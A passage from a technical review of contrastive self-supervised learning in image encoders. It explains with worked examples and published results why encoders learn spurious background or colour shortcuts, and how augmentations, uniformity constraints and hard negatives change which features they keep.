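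With three dimensions, the encoder keeps both features, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Leaving out the constant and a common factor, the background is ±0.84 and the class ±0.63, so a cow on grass is at (0.84, 0.63) and a camel on sand at (−0.84, −0.63). A max-margin probe is a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If it is trained on these two aligned groups only, its boundary lies halfway between them, so it weights the two features in proportion to their size. A cow on grass then scores 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10. A cow on sand scores 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, so the probe misclassifies it as a camel, and it likewise misclassifies every camel on grass as a cow.

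As with the toy encoder earlier, training the probe on labels from all four groups fixes it. In this example, labels for just the cows and camels on grass would be enough, because the background is the same for both and can't help the probe tell them apart. Shen and colleagues describe a similar benign case, in which encoders trained on unlabelled photographs and sketches represented the two kinds of picture quite differently. A classifier trained on labelled photographs still worked on sketches, because the encoders represented the kind of picture separately from the class.

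The background eigenvalue minus the class eigenvalue is always twice the difference between the same-background link and the same-class link, here 2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.30. The background therefore has the larger eigenvalue whenever the same-background link is stronger.

### What the model explains, and what it leaves open

Since the four groups are of equal size, the bias in the example comes entirely from the augmentations, so rebalancing the pretraining data should not be enough to remove it. Hamidieh and colleagues rebalanced SimSiam's pretraining data by discarding images from the larger groups until all groups were equal in size. Worst-group accuracy rose by 3.9 points on MetaShift and by less than a point on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell by 10.6 points on coloured MNIST and 14.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. When they instead repeated images from the smaller groups, the changes ranged from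 +4.1 points on CelebA to −19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. These results agree with the model but support it only weakly, because discarding images leaves less to learn from and repeating them adds nothing new.

The model explains the balanced probe's results less well. In the three-dimensional case, this probe classifies every group correctly, but in the experiments it often did badly. The model can account for this only if the class feature is missing or very faint, as in the two-dimensional case. That could happen even in an encoder that outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers, because real photographs have far more than three features, and every feature with stronger links than the class takes up a dimension first. Limited data and incomplete training, which the model does not cover, could also leave the class feature faint.

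The proof also doesn't cover SimSiam, the method Hamidieh and colleagues used in most of their experiments. It uses the spectral contrastive loss, which pushes all pairs apart, whereas SimSiam has no negatives. Hamidieh and colleagues chose the spectral loss because it performs about as well as other contrastive losses and is easier to analyse. Their SimCLR encoders, which did use negatives, had similar weaknesses to the SimSiam ones, so the conclusion may well hold for both methods.

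Two symbols also change meaning in the published derivation. In the definitions, α is the connectivity between groups that share the spurious attribute, and β is the connectivity between groups that share the class. In the formula for the simplified model, these meanings are swapped, and the expressions for the sizes of the two features are correct with the swapped meanings. The corollary then assumes that α is larger than β, which would make the class feature larger, but still concludes that a max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature. The eigenvalues worked out above do not use these symbols, and they support the conclusion that Hamidieh and colleagues state in words, at least for a probe trained on aligned examples.

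### Augmentations that break the link

The same reasoning implies that a different augmentation can remove the bias. Suppose the augmentation gives each view a new background, grass or sand with equal probability. Views of the same class made up 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 of each row, which now splits into 0.35 for each background. The remaining 0.30 splits into 0.15 for each. The eigenvalue of the background becomes 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0, while that of the class is still 0.40. Even a two-dimensional representation then keeps the class, and a probe trained only on aligned examples gets all four groups right.

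Chen and colleagues suspected that encoders trained with SimCLR could match crops by their colours, and colour distortion has a similar effect on this shortcut. Randomly distorting the colours of each view makes colour an unreliable way to find the positive. Chen and colleagues trained encoders at several strengths of distortion and compared them with networks trained with labels. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

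| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| 1, with blurring | 64.5 | 75.4 |

Stronger colour distortion helps SimCLR and slightly harms the network trained with labels, as one would expect if colour is a shortcut for matching views but a mildly useful clue to the class. Chen and colleagues offered the shortcut only as a conjecture, and these averages don't show which features the encoders used. The results do suggest that the encoders of Hamidieh and colleagues, which were trained without colour jitter, lacked a standard protection against this shortcut. In Waterbirds, where colour helps to tell land from water, this may have made the encoders rely more on the background.

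*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) proves a result of this kind for a small neural network. In its model, each example is the sum of a signal and noise. The signal combines a few features from a list that all examples share. The noise is much larger and different in every example. Without augmentation, the two views of an example are identical, and the noise is the best way to match them because both views share it and no other example does. Wen and Li prove that the network's output then depends almost entirely on the noise, and that a linear classifier trained on that output fails however many labels it gets.

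Wen and Li's augmentation, RandomMask, is a simplified form of cropping. It gives a random half of the input values to one view and the rest to the other. The noise in one half can't be predicted from the noise in the other, so the network can no longer use noise to match the views. Each signal feature is spread over many values and appears in both halves. The network therefore learns the signal and discards the noise, and a linear classifier on its output is almost always right. The augmentation makes the unwanted feature differ between the two views while the wanted one stays the same, which Wen and Li call feature decoupling.

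They also looked for the effect in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. With cropping alone, the networks learned filters that mixed colours. With colour distortion added, they learned clearer edges and shapes, and their representations formed separate clusters. The evidence is mostly visual, but it fits the results of Chen and colleagues.

Wen and Li use "spurious" to mean noise that is peculiar to one example. Grass is different because many photographs share it, it fills much of the picture, and it appears in both halves after masking, just as the signal does. Feature decoupling therefore implies that an encoder trained with crops should learn grass. The proof supports distorting colours, but it gives no reason to expect that cropping protects against backgrounds.

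### Content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, state more generally what an encoder keeps. They assume that a set of hidden factors generates each image. The factors that augmentation never changes are its content, and those it may change are its style. They then consider an encoder that makes the two views' outputs as similar as possible while spreading its outputs as evenly as possible. InfoNCE approaches this goal as the number of negatives grows. They prove that such an encoder's output contains all the information about the content and none about the style, apart from what the content itself reveals.

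The proof works only if the image determines the factors, every style factor has some chance of changing, and the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors. The data must also be unlimited, and every combination of factors must be possible, which rules out a collection with no cows on sand. Content and style may otherwise depend on each other, so the result allows for spurious associations.

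"Content" here means whatever augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not a later task needs it. If no augmentation changes the ground, the encoder should keep it. The theorem implies that the encoder also keeps the animal, provided that augmentation leaves the animal unchanged. To see what real augmentations do, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of three-dimensional object under varying positions, rotations and colours. The kind of object and the colour of the background were independent. They trained an encoder with eight outputs and tested how well each factor could be predicted from those outputs. In both columns of the table, 1 is a perfect score.

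| Change between the two views | Kind of object | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| New positions, by rendering the scene again | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background colour perfectly but lost the object completely. Its accuracy on the object was 0.14, the same as guessing among seven kinds. This happened even though the background colour and the object were not associated in the data. Adding colour distortion reversed the result. This experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that the choice of augmentation can decide which of two features an encoder learns.

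In the last row, the researchers moved the object and the spotlight and rendered the scene again instead of cropping it. The encoder kept both the object and the background colour, as the theorem predicts. A crop also changes where the object appears, but it can cut off the parts that identify the object, so the two views no longer fully share it. Almost any crop still contains some of the background colour. This is probably why, contrary to the theory, the encoder favoured the background colour over the object when it was trained on crops.

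In a simulation in the same paper, the encoder's output predicted only 7% of the variation in style when the style factors were independent and all of them changed. It predicted 80% when some of the factors stayed the same and style also depended on content. Some of that predictability is unavoidable, because if cows usually stand on grass, even an encoder that represents only the animal allows a decent guess about the ground. A probe that can predict the background is therefore better evidence that the encoder represents it if the data has equal groups, as in the balanced version of Waterbirds.

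### Replacing the background

Cropping and colour distortion leave a meadow recognisable as a meadow. A more direct remedy is to give the two views different backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, July 2026) does this with an image generator. One program finds the object in each training image, and a second traces its outline. The generator then makes four versions of the image, each with a new background around the object. For Waterbirds, the backgrounds are an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. Two versions of the same bird form a positive pair, so the background no longer helps to match them.

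Yadav and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on these pairs for ten epochs, and then fine-tuned it with labels using group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds, 81.7% on MetaShift and 87.4% on fox and wolf photographs from the NICO++ collection. Ordinary training with labels reached 70.8%, 61.3% and 74.9%.

Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the contrastive stage. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 91.6% on Waterbirds in the same comparison without any new backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer reached 92.3% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on NICO++, well within the margins of error. The lead is clearer only on MetaShift, at 3.4 points over a method that recombines parts of existing images. That version of MetaShift tests cats and dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training, so its figures can't be compared with those of Hamidieh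 and colleagues.

To measure the effect of the contrastive stage, Yadav and colleagues left it out and fine-tuned directly on the generated images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. This 2.9-point drop is evidence that pairing different backgrounds helps, but leaving out the stage also removed ten epochs of training. A better control would have kept those epochs but taken both views from the same generated image. Using one learning rate for all layers caused a larger drop, of 6.7 points. The researchers also did not test the frozen encoder with a linear probe, which would have shown how much of the background it still represented.

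According to the text, each generated image belongs to the group of its new background. But the group sizes listed for Waterbirds after generation are exactly five times the original ones, as if every image had kept its old group. Group DRO would behave differently with the two labellings, and it isn't clear which one produced the results.

The method also needs class labels, even in the contrastive stage, because the program that finds the object takes the label as a prompt. It required 19,024 generated images for the 4,756 training images in Waterbirds, and would require about five million for ImageNet.

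### Knowing what to vary

Yadav and colleagues could replace the backgrounds because they knew that the background was the problem. They did not need to know every background in advance. For the foxes and wolves, they tested on autumn scenes and dim light, and kept both out of the generator's prompts. But someone had to decide to keep the animal and change its surroundings. Replacing a spurious feature is harder when it has no clear boundary in the image. In the chest X-rays, a patient's age affects the whole image, so nobody can cut out the medical findings and paste them into a younger patient's X-ray.

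Augmentations remove useful information when they are based on a wrong guess about which features matter. In the experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, combining small crops with colour distortion preserved the object perfectly but left almost no trace of the background colour, so any later task that needed that colour would fail.

*Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (Tang, Tan and Han, 2026) shows that this limit is partly mathematical. In its analysis of spectral contrastive learning, a feature's value is the square of how strongly the two views share it, multiplied by how much the later tasks need it. In the original four-group example, the squares are 0.70² = 0.49 for the background and 0.40² = 0.16 for the class. If the encoder has room for only one of the two, the background is the better choice unless the later tasks need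 the class about three times as much. Training without labels measures only how strongly the views share each feature, not how much the tasks need it. The paper also proves that when the views share many features equally strongly, no method that chooses features without information about the tasks has a better worst case than the spectral method.

Knowing which features tasks tend to need can help correct the representation. In a simulation, estimating these features from 2,000 labelled tasks and correcting the representation accordingly reduced the share of the obtainable signal it missed from 85.8% to 0.3%. This works when the sampled tasks resemble the later ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, encoders already kept most of the signal for classes outside the sample, and correcting them with labels from other classes sometimes lowered accuracy.

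## Why does a low contrastive loss not rule out shortcuts?

Augmentations determine which features the two views share, but several features usually survive them. Two views of a cow in a meadow may both show the grass and the animal. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder may not learn both, however low its loss, even though two features distinguish images better than one. Later work has tried to explain which features an encoder learns.

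### Two encoders with the same loss

Robinson and colleagues assume that hidden features generate each image, and that each feature's value is random and independent of the others. As before, an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs carry no information about that feature, and distinguishes the feature if different values never give the same output.

They study InfoNCE as the number of negatives grows without limit. Apart from constants, the loss then splits into two parts:

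$$L(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

x and x⁺ are two views of one image, x⁻ is a view of a random image, f maps a view to the encoder's output, a point on a sphere, and 𝔼 is an average. The first part measures alignment, and is zero when the two views of each image have the same output. The second part measures spread, often called uniformity, and is lowest when the outputs cover the sphere evenly. Neither part refers to any particular feature.

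In their first proposition, Robinson and colleagues consider features uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's outputs. For any such feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses the feature or distinguishes it.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose each picture shows an arrow on a coloured background. The arrow can point in any direction and the background can have any hue on the colour wheel, with all combinations equally common. The augmentation changes neither the arrow's direction nor the background's hue, and the encoder outputs a point on a circle.

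One encoder outputs the hue. Both views have the same hue, so the alignment part is zero, and all hues are equally common, so the outputs cover the circle evenly. The same reasoning applies to a second encoder that outputs the arrow's direction. At a temperature of 0.5, the spread part is about 0.82 for both encoders, compared with 2 for a collapsed encoder that gives every picture the same output. No encoder can get below this 0.82, even one that combines hue and direction.

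The hue encoder suppresses the arrow completely. Its outputs have the same distribution whether the arrow points left or right, so no probe could recover the direction. Longer training or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because the loss is already at its minimum.

### How far the proof reaches

The proposition explains suppression but not spurious association, because its features are independent. If 95% of cows stood on grass and 95% of camels on sand, a probe could identify the animal 95% of the time from an encoder that represented only the ground, so by the strict definition the encoder would not suppress the animal. The proposition shows how an encoder can miss a core feature when an easier one is present, whether or not the two are correlated.

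It also shows only that both encoders exist. It doesn't explain why training would find the one that ignores the arrow rather than the one that ignores the hue.

Real features also rarely fill a sphere. Trifeature has only ten colours, so an encoder that used colour alone would give many different images the same output, and its loss would be higher than if it also used shape and texture. But the difference can be small. Suppose an anchor has 1,000 negatives, about as many as Robinson and colleagues used, the temperature is 0.5, and two images have a similarity of 1 if the encoder can't tell them apart and 0 otherwise. About 100 negatives would share the anchor's colour, while only one would share its colour, shape and texture.

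| What the encoder uses | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 6.91 |
| Colour | 5.41 |
| Colour, shape and texture | 4.92 |

An encoder that learns only colour achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in loss. An encoder that learns everything still reaches a lower loss, but most of the incentive to learn shape and texture is gone.

### Loss and error in trained encoders

Robinson and colleagues tested whether a lower loss goes with better features in practice. Using SimCLR with different settings, they trained 33 ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits, where copies of a handwritten digit cover a photograph of an object. For each data set, they correlated the encoders' loss with the error of a linear probe on each feature.

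In Trifeature, encoders with a lower loss had lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. In STL-digits, they had lower error on the digits but higher error on the objects. A developer who chose among the Trifeature encoders by their loss would have picked one that was good at colour and poor at shape.

The encoders behind this result came from experiments that varied the temperature or the hardness of the negatives, and Robinson and colleagues recomputed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. An encoder trained at 0.5 with ordinary negatives had been minimising exactly this loss, while one trained at a much lower temperature had been minimising a different one. The correlations may therefore mainly reflect which training settings favour colour and which favour shape. They do not show that an encoder gets worse at shape as its own loss falls during training.

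The Trifeature experiments also omitted colour distortion and greyscale conversion to avoid damaging the colour feature. This was necessary, but it removed the usual protection against a colour shortcut. The STL-digits correlations come from only seven runs, one per setting.

### Competing features in one image

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) ran the earliest systematic experiments on this competition in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They put two unrelated features into the same image, made one gradually easier to use, and measured the effect on the other.

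In one data set, they laid nine copies of a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digit images they used. A digit image that appears on every photograph can't help to tell photographs apart, but it becomes more useful for this as the number of different digit images grows. As that number grew, SimCLR's encoders got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. Networks trained with the ImageNet labels kept almost the same accuracy throughout, so the digits had not made the objects much harder to see.

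A second data set had two digits on a blank canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit always measured 20 × 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a linear probe in recognising the fixed-size digit.

| Size of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
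| 40 × 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. The encoder still recognised the large digit at least 98.7% of the time. The lower temperature only delayed the fall.

When Chen, Luo and Li placed eight digits of equal size on the canvas, SimCLR's accuracy was about 99%, the same as with one digit, so the presence of several objects alone was not the cause. Cropping probably contributed, since a random crop is more likely to cut off a small digit than a large one that fills most of the canvas. This makes the large digit more reliable for matching two views, as the background colour was in the rendered scenes of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

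In a third experiment, they ruled out cropping. They added channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, and filled them with a random binary number that was the same at every pixel and in both views. Augmentation did not change the number. On handwritten digits, a few such bits sharply reduced the probe's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely.

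A 15-bit number can take 32,768 values. If an anchor has 1,022 negatives, the chance that any of them has the same number is about 3%, so the encoder can nearly always find the positive from the bits alone. Larger batches make such matches more common, but one more bit offsets a doubling of the batch size. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

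The problem persisted across several versions of the loss, different batch sizes and MoCo's queue of negatives. It also appeared in a preliminary test of BYOL, which uses no negatives. A variational autoencoder was affected much less, which makes sense because it learns by reconstructing its input, and knowing the random number doesn't help to reconstruct the picture.

These images are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge, and real photographs don't contain an identifying number that augmentation leaves unchanged. The experiments also involve no spurious association, because the researchers assigned the digits and bits at random. But the experiments do show that suppression happens in trained networks and can be almost total.

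### Which solution does training find?

Robinson and colleagues' proposition leaves open which of the equally good encoders training will produce. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) give an answer for a simple model in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. They argue that training favours simple solutions, and that these tend to leave out weak features.

In their model, each example is a sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, one irrelevant feature from a list, and noise. The class might be dog or cat, the subclass fluffy or smooth, and the irrelevant feature a type of background. All combinations are equally common. The encoder is linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. It trains on the spectral contrastive loss described in the previous section.

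In the earlier four-group example, augmentation preserved the background more reliably than the class, so the encoder kept the background. Here, augmentation replaces the noise but leaves every feature intact, so the loss does not favor one feature over another. Xue and colleagues therefore look at the simplest encoder among those with the lowest loss, which they define as the one with the smallest norm (the sum of squared weights).

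Suppose there is only one type of irrelevant feature and the encoder has three outputs. One output is constant, as in the four-group example, leaving two for features. At the lowest loss, each feature must have a variance of 1 in the output, so a feature that varies little in the input needs large weights. The squared weight is roughly 1 divided by the feature's input variance.

| Feature | Variance in the input | Squared weight needed |
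|---|---|---|
| Background | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Fluffy or smooth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog or cat | 0.64 | 1.56 |

Encoding any two of these three features gives the same loss. The background and the coat have the smallest total weight of any pair, at 1.67, so the simplest encoder leaves out whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A fourth output would let the encoder represent all three features.

Xue and colleagues prove the general version. If features with larger variance fill the encoder's output dimensions, some encoder with the lowest loss still represents the class, but the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest norm gives the class feature no weight. Ordinary gradient descent behaved similarly in a simulation with 2,000 inputs, where the weights on the class feature dropped once an irrelevant feature had larger variance. When the two variances were equal, training could end with either feature.

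The theorem implies that more outputs should help. To test this, Xue and colleagues followed Chen, Luo and Li in adding random bits to images. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, raising the network's width setting from 4 to 128 increased accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10 with two bits, accuracy on the finer of two sets of labels rose from 34.4% to 76.7%. Some of the improvement must come from the greater width itself, since a wider network usually learns better features even without a shortcut. Training the same networks on images without the bits would have separated the two effects.

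More outputs don't always help, and they made little difference on handwritten digits with 15 random bits. A further theorem by Xue and colleagues covers this case. It assumes that there are so many irrelevant features that almost every image has its own, and that augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but preserves the irrelevant ones. The simplest encoder then gives the class no weight, however many outputs it has, and the irrelevant feature identifies each image. The remedy is an augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant feature.

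Xue and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest norm, and they note that researchers still disagree about its preferences in closely related problems. Their model also has no projection head. SimCLR users train with one, then discard it and keep the representation before it, which may retain features that the head drops. Finally, the theorems assume that every combination of features is equally common, so they do not show whether an association between class and background would strengthen or weaken the suppression.

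### Labels can suppress features too

Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to add views of other examples from an anchor's class to its positives, so the loss is lowest when all training examples of a class have the same output. Differences within a class, such as those between fluffy and smooth dogs, can then disappear, an effect called class collapse.

Class collapse, like suppression, does not follow from the loss alone. Xue and colleagues prove that some encoders with the lowest loss separate the subclasses on new examples, but that the simplest such encoder does not. They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the subclasses early in training. In their simulations, it later unlearned them.

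They observed the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 broad classes. A probe for the 100 finer classes improved for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then got worse, while accuracy on the broad classes kept rising. Stopping earlier would have given a better encoder for the finer task, but nobody could have known this from the loss or the accuracy on the broad classes.

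Training on the sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses can prevent both problems, because the labels make the class feature useful and telling individual images apart makes the subclass useful. Xue and colleagues prove this for the simplest solution in their model. The table shows their results, in per cent, on CIFAR-100 with one random bit.

| Loss | 100 finer classes | 20 broad classes |
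|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1 | 61.1 |
| Unsupervised | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| Both | 35.7 | 63.9 |

The combination did best on both tasks, but it beat the better single loss by only 1.6 points on the finer classes and 2.8 on the broad ones. It also requires labels during pretraining, so it can't be used with only unlabelled images.

### How spreading the outputs can help

Xue and colleagues' simplest encoder keeps the features that vary most. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) similarly shows that contrastive learning with a simplified loss is a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Among features that augmentation leaves unchanged, contrastive learning with this loss favours those whose values are more spread out.

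Large variation can also mislead an encoder when the background differs between the two views. Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, study this case and show that the spread part of the loss gives some protection. In their model, the two views in a pair are

$$x = Aw + Bh + \varepsilon, \qquad x^+ = Aw + Bh' + \varepsilon'$$

Both contain the same signal w, while the backgrounds h and h′ and the noise terms ε and ε′ are independent. The matrices A and B determine where signal and background appear in the data and how strong they are. The analysis assumes that signal and background lie in orthogonal directions, that all random quantities are normally distributed, and that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Wu and colleagues expect the main results to hold if these assumptions are relaxed somewhat.

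The baseline, PCA+, uses alignment alone. It picks the directions in which the two views have the largest covariance, and avoids collapse by requiring these directions to be perpendicular and of length 1. This works perfectly with unlimited data, because independent backgrounds have no covariance, but with limited data they have some by chance.

One of Wu and colleagues' simulations has 1,000 pairs, a signal with a variance of 10 and a background with a variance of 500, and noise adds 1 to each variance. Two independent backgrounds of this size will typically have a chance covariance of about 501/√1,000, or 16, which can be positive or negative. This can exceed the signal's true covariance of 10, and PCA+ may then pick out the background instead of the signal.

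PCA++ adds a uniformity constraint, which requires the outputs to be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Each direction's score is then its covariance divided by its total variance. The background's score drops from 16 to 16/501, or about 0.03, which is well below the signal's score of 10/11, or about 0.91.

Wu and colleagues prove that the difference between PCA+ and PCA++ can be large. Suppose the data have as many dimensions as samples, and contain one signal with a variance of 10 and one background with a variance of 10,000. In the limit of large samples, the squared cosine between PCA+'s estimate and the true signal direction can't exceed 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. For PCA++, it approaches 0.9 however strong the background is. They get this stability by applying the constraint only in the few directions where the data vary most, because variance estimates are unreliable in the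 others. Without this step, the results became erratic once there were more dimensions than samples. The user has to choose how many directions to keep, and keeping too few could discard a weak signal.

Another test used 5,000 pairs of images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA failed to separate the two digits, PCA+ separated them partially, and PCA++ separated them clearly. The evidence is limited to plots without accuracy figures, and all three methods are linear.

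Wu and colleagues think their result explains why controlling the spread of the outputs makes methods like SimCLR more robust. Ghanooni et al. (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* that a related approach made SimCLR and SimSiam more robust.

The protection applies only to backgrounds that change between views. With ordinary crops of a cow in a meadow, both views show the same grass, so in this model the grass is part of the shared signal w. If the grass had a variance of 500, its score would be 0.998 (500/501), compared with 0.91 for an animal with a variance of 10. An encoder with room for only one feature would still encode the grass. An encoder with room for two would encode both, and the uniformity constraint would give them equal variance, so the grass would no longer outweigh the animal.

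## Do harder negatives help?

An encoder can reach a low loss using the background alone, partly because most negatives are easy. If half of the negatives for a cow on grass are camels on sand, the encoder can tell those from the anchor by the ground. A camel on grass would be more instructive because it shares the anchor's background. Several methods therefore concentrate training on hard negatives, which are those the encoder currently places close to the anchor. In experiments, this changes which features an encoder learns, but learning one feature better tends to mean learning another worse. Hard negatives are also a problem when the data have a strong spurious association, because most of the hardest ones are then likely to belong to the anchor's own class.

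### Weighting negatives by similarity

The sampler that most of this work builds on comes from Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. They wanted negatives that belong to a different class from the anchor but that the encoder places near it. Without labels, a program can only approximate the first condition, and the method does so with a correction for false negatives, described below. To meet the second, it draws negatives from the distribution

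$$q(x^-) \propto e^{\beta\, s(x,\,x^-)}\; p(x^-)$$

where p is the ordinary distribution of the data, s is the similarity between anchor and negative after scaling by the temperature, and β is a number that sets the hardness. At β = 0 every negative counts equally. As β grows, the most similar negatives count for more and more.

The method reweights the negatives already in the batch, so the program doesn't need to search for new images. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by that negative's weight divided by the average weight. This adds two lines of code and almost no computation. The paper's pseudocode multiplies by β where the formula has β in the exponent, and the two agree only at β = 1. Anyone who reimplements the method should follow the formula.

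### Temperature as hardness

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Robinson, Sun and colleagues, whose proof about shortcuts appeared in the previous section, show that the loss pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to that negative's term in the denominator of InfoNCE. In the first worked example, with a second cow on grass at a similarity of 0.6 and a camel on sand at 0.1, the cow receives 73% of the push at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the terms are 403 and 2.7, so the cow receives 99%.

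The sampler's weight multiplies the same term. If the weights stay fixed during an update, the exponent for each negative is multiplied by β + 1, as if the temperature for the negatives had been divided by β + 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a β of 4 therefore splits the push between the two negatives the same way as a temperature of 0.1. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues found that values of β between 0.5 and 2 tend to work well, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature for the negatives from 0.5 to between 0.33 and 0.17.

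The two methods treat the positive differently. In the example its similarity to the anchor was 0.8.

| Setting | Second cow's share of the push | Probability given to the positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 52% | 0.65 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 99% | 88% | 0.13 |
| Temperature 0.5, β = 4 | 99% | 43% | 0.84 |

A low temperature enlarges the positive's term along with the others, so the positive stands out more. The sampler doesn't change the positive's term, but in effect it replaces the camel with another hard cow, which makes the positive harder to find. The encoder is the same in all three rows, so comparing losses across settings is little help in judging which encoder is better.

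### The hardest negative changes during training

Suppose an encoder relies mainly on the background, and the anchor is a cow on grass. The encoder gives a camel on grass a similarity of 0.8, a cow on a beach 0.3 and a camel on sand 0.0. The table shows how the sampler would divide the weight among these three negatives. To keep the arithmetic simple, β is 5 and multiplies the plain cosine similarity, which corresponds to a β of 2.5 on the paper's scale at a temperature of 0.5. The last two columns show the same negatives after the encoder has come to rely mainly on the species.

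| Negative | Similarity, background encoder | Share of weight | Similarity, species encoder | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on grass | 0.8 | 91% | 0.3 | 7% |
| Cow on a beach | 0.3 | 7% | 0.8 | 91% |
| Camel on sand | 0.0 | 2% | 0.0 | 2% |

At first nearly all the weight falls on the camel on grass. The encoder represents it as similar to the anchor because of the grass, so pushing the two apart weakens the encoder's response to grass and encourages it to encode the animal. A user who wants to recognise animals would want both changes.

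Once the encoder relies on the species, the cow on the beach becomes the hardest negative, because it and the anchor are both cows. Pushing the two apart now weakens the core feature. The sampler selects negatives that weaken whichever feature the encoder is using most, regardless of which one a later task will need. At best, training might settle where the encoder uses both features about equally. A camel on grass and a cow on a beach would then be equally hard negatives, and the core feature would at least be available to a probe.

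Hard negatives in real photographs are less tidy, since they can share useful features with an image as well as spurious ones. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues looked up the ten hardest negatives for a picture of a monkey, from a batch of 128, using an encoder trained with ordinary SimCLR on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The negatives shared the monkey's browns and greens and the texture of its fur. They also tended to show animals, while a random sample included machines. Pushing such images away works against the encoder's use of colour and texture, but also against whatever it has learned about animals.

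### Trading one feature for another

In 2021, Robinson, Sun and colleagues tested this on the artificial images in Trifeature. They trained one series of encoders at different temperatures and another with different values of β, then used a linear probe to measure how well each encoder represented each feature.

When telling images apart was easy, with a high temperature or a small β, the encoders represented colour well and shape and texture badly. Making the task harder, with a low temperature or a large β, improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Colour is an easy feature here in the sense that a linear probe can read it fairly accurately from an untrained network.

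On STL-digits, too, harder settings improved recognition of the object in the photograph and worsened recognition of the digit. At the easiest settings, training made objects harder for the probe to recognise than they were before.

These results are given only as plots, and the probe's accuracy on colour fluctuated a good deal during training. Each setting on STL-digits was run only once. But the direction of the effect is the same for two data sets and two ways of adjusting hardness. It also agrees with Chen, Luo and Li's results on two-digit images, where the low temperature kept the small digit recognisable for longer as the large one grew.

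Trading colour for shape helps if colour is the spurious feature and shape the core one, but it would harm a task such as sorting ripe fruit from unripe. The experiments show that the hardness of the negatives determines which of several competing features an encoder keeps. They don't show what hardness does when two of those features nearly always occur together, because neither data set contains a spurious association.

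### A feature that all the negatives share

Robinson, Sun and colleagues explain the trade-off with a second proposition. Their first showed that an encoder can reach the lowest loss whether or not it represents a given feature. The second covers training in which each anchor has the same value of some feature as its positive and all its negatives. Under the same assumptions, every encoder that reaches the lowest loss then suppresses that feature completely. The shared value can differ between anchors. For example, a grass anchor may be compared only with grass negatives, and a sand anchor only with sand negatives.

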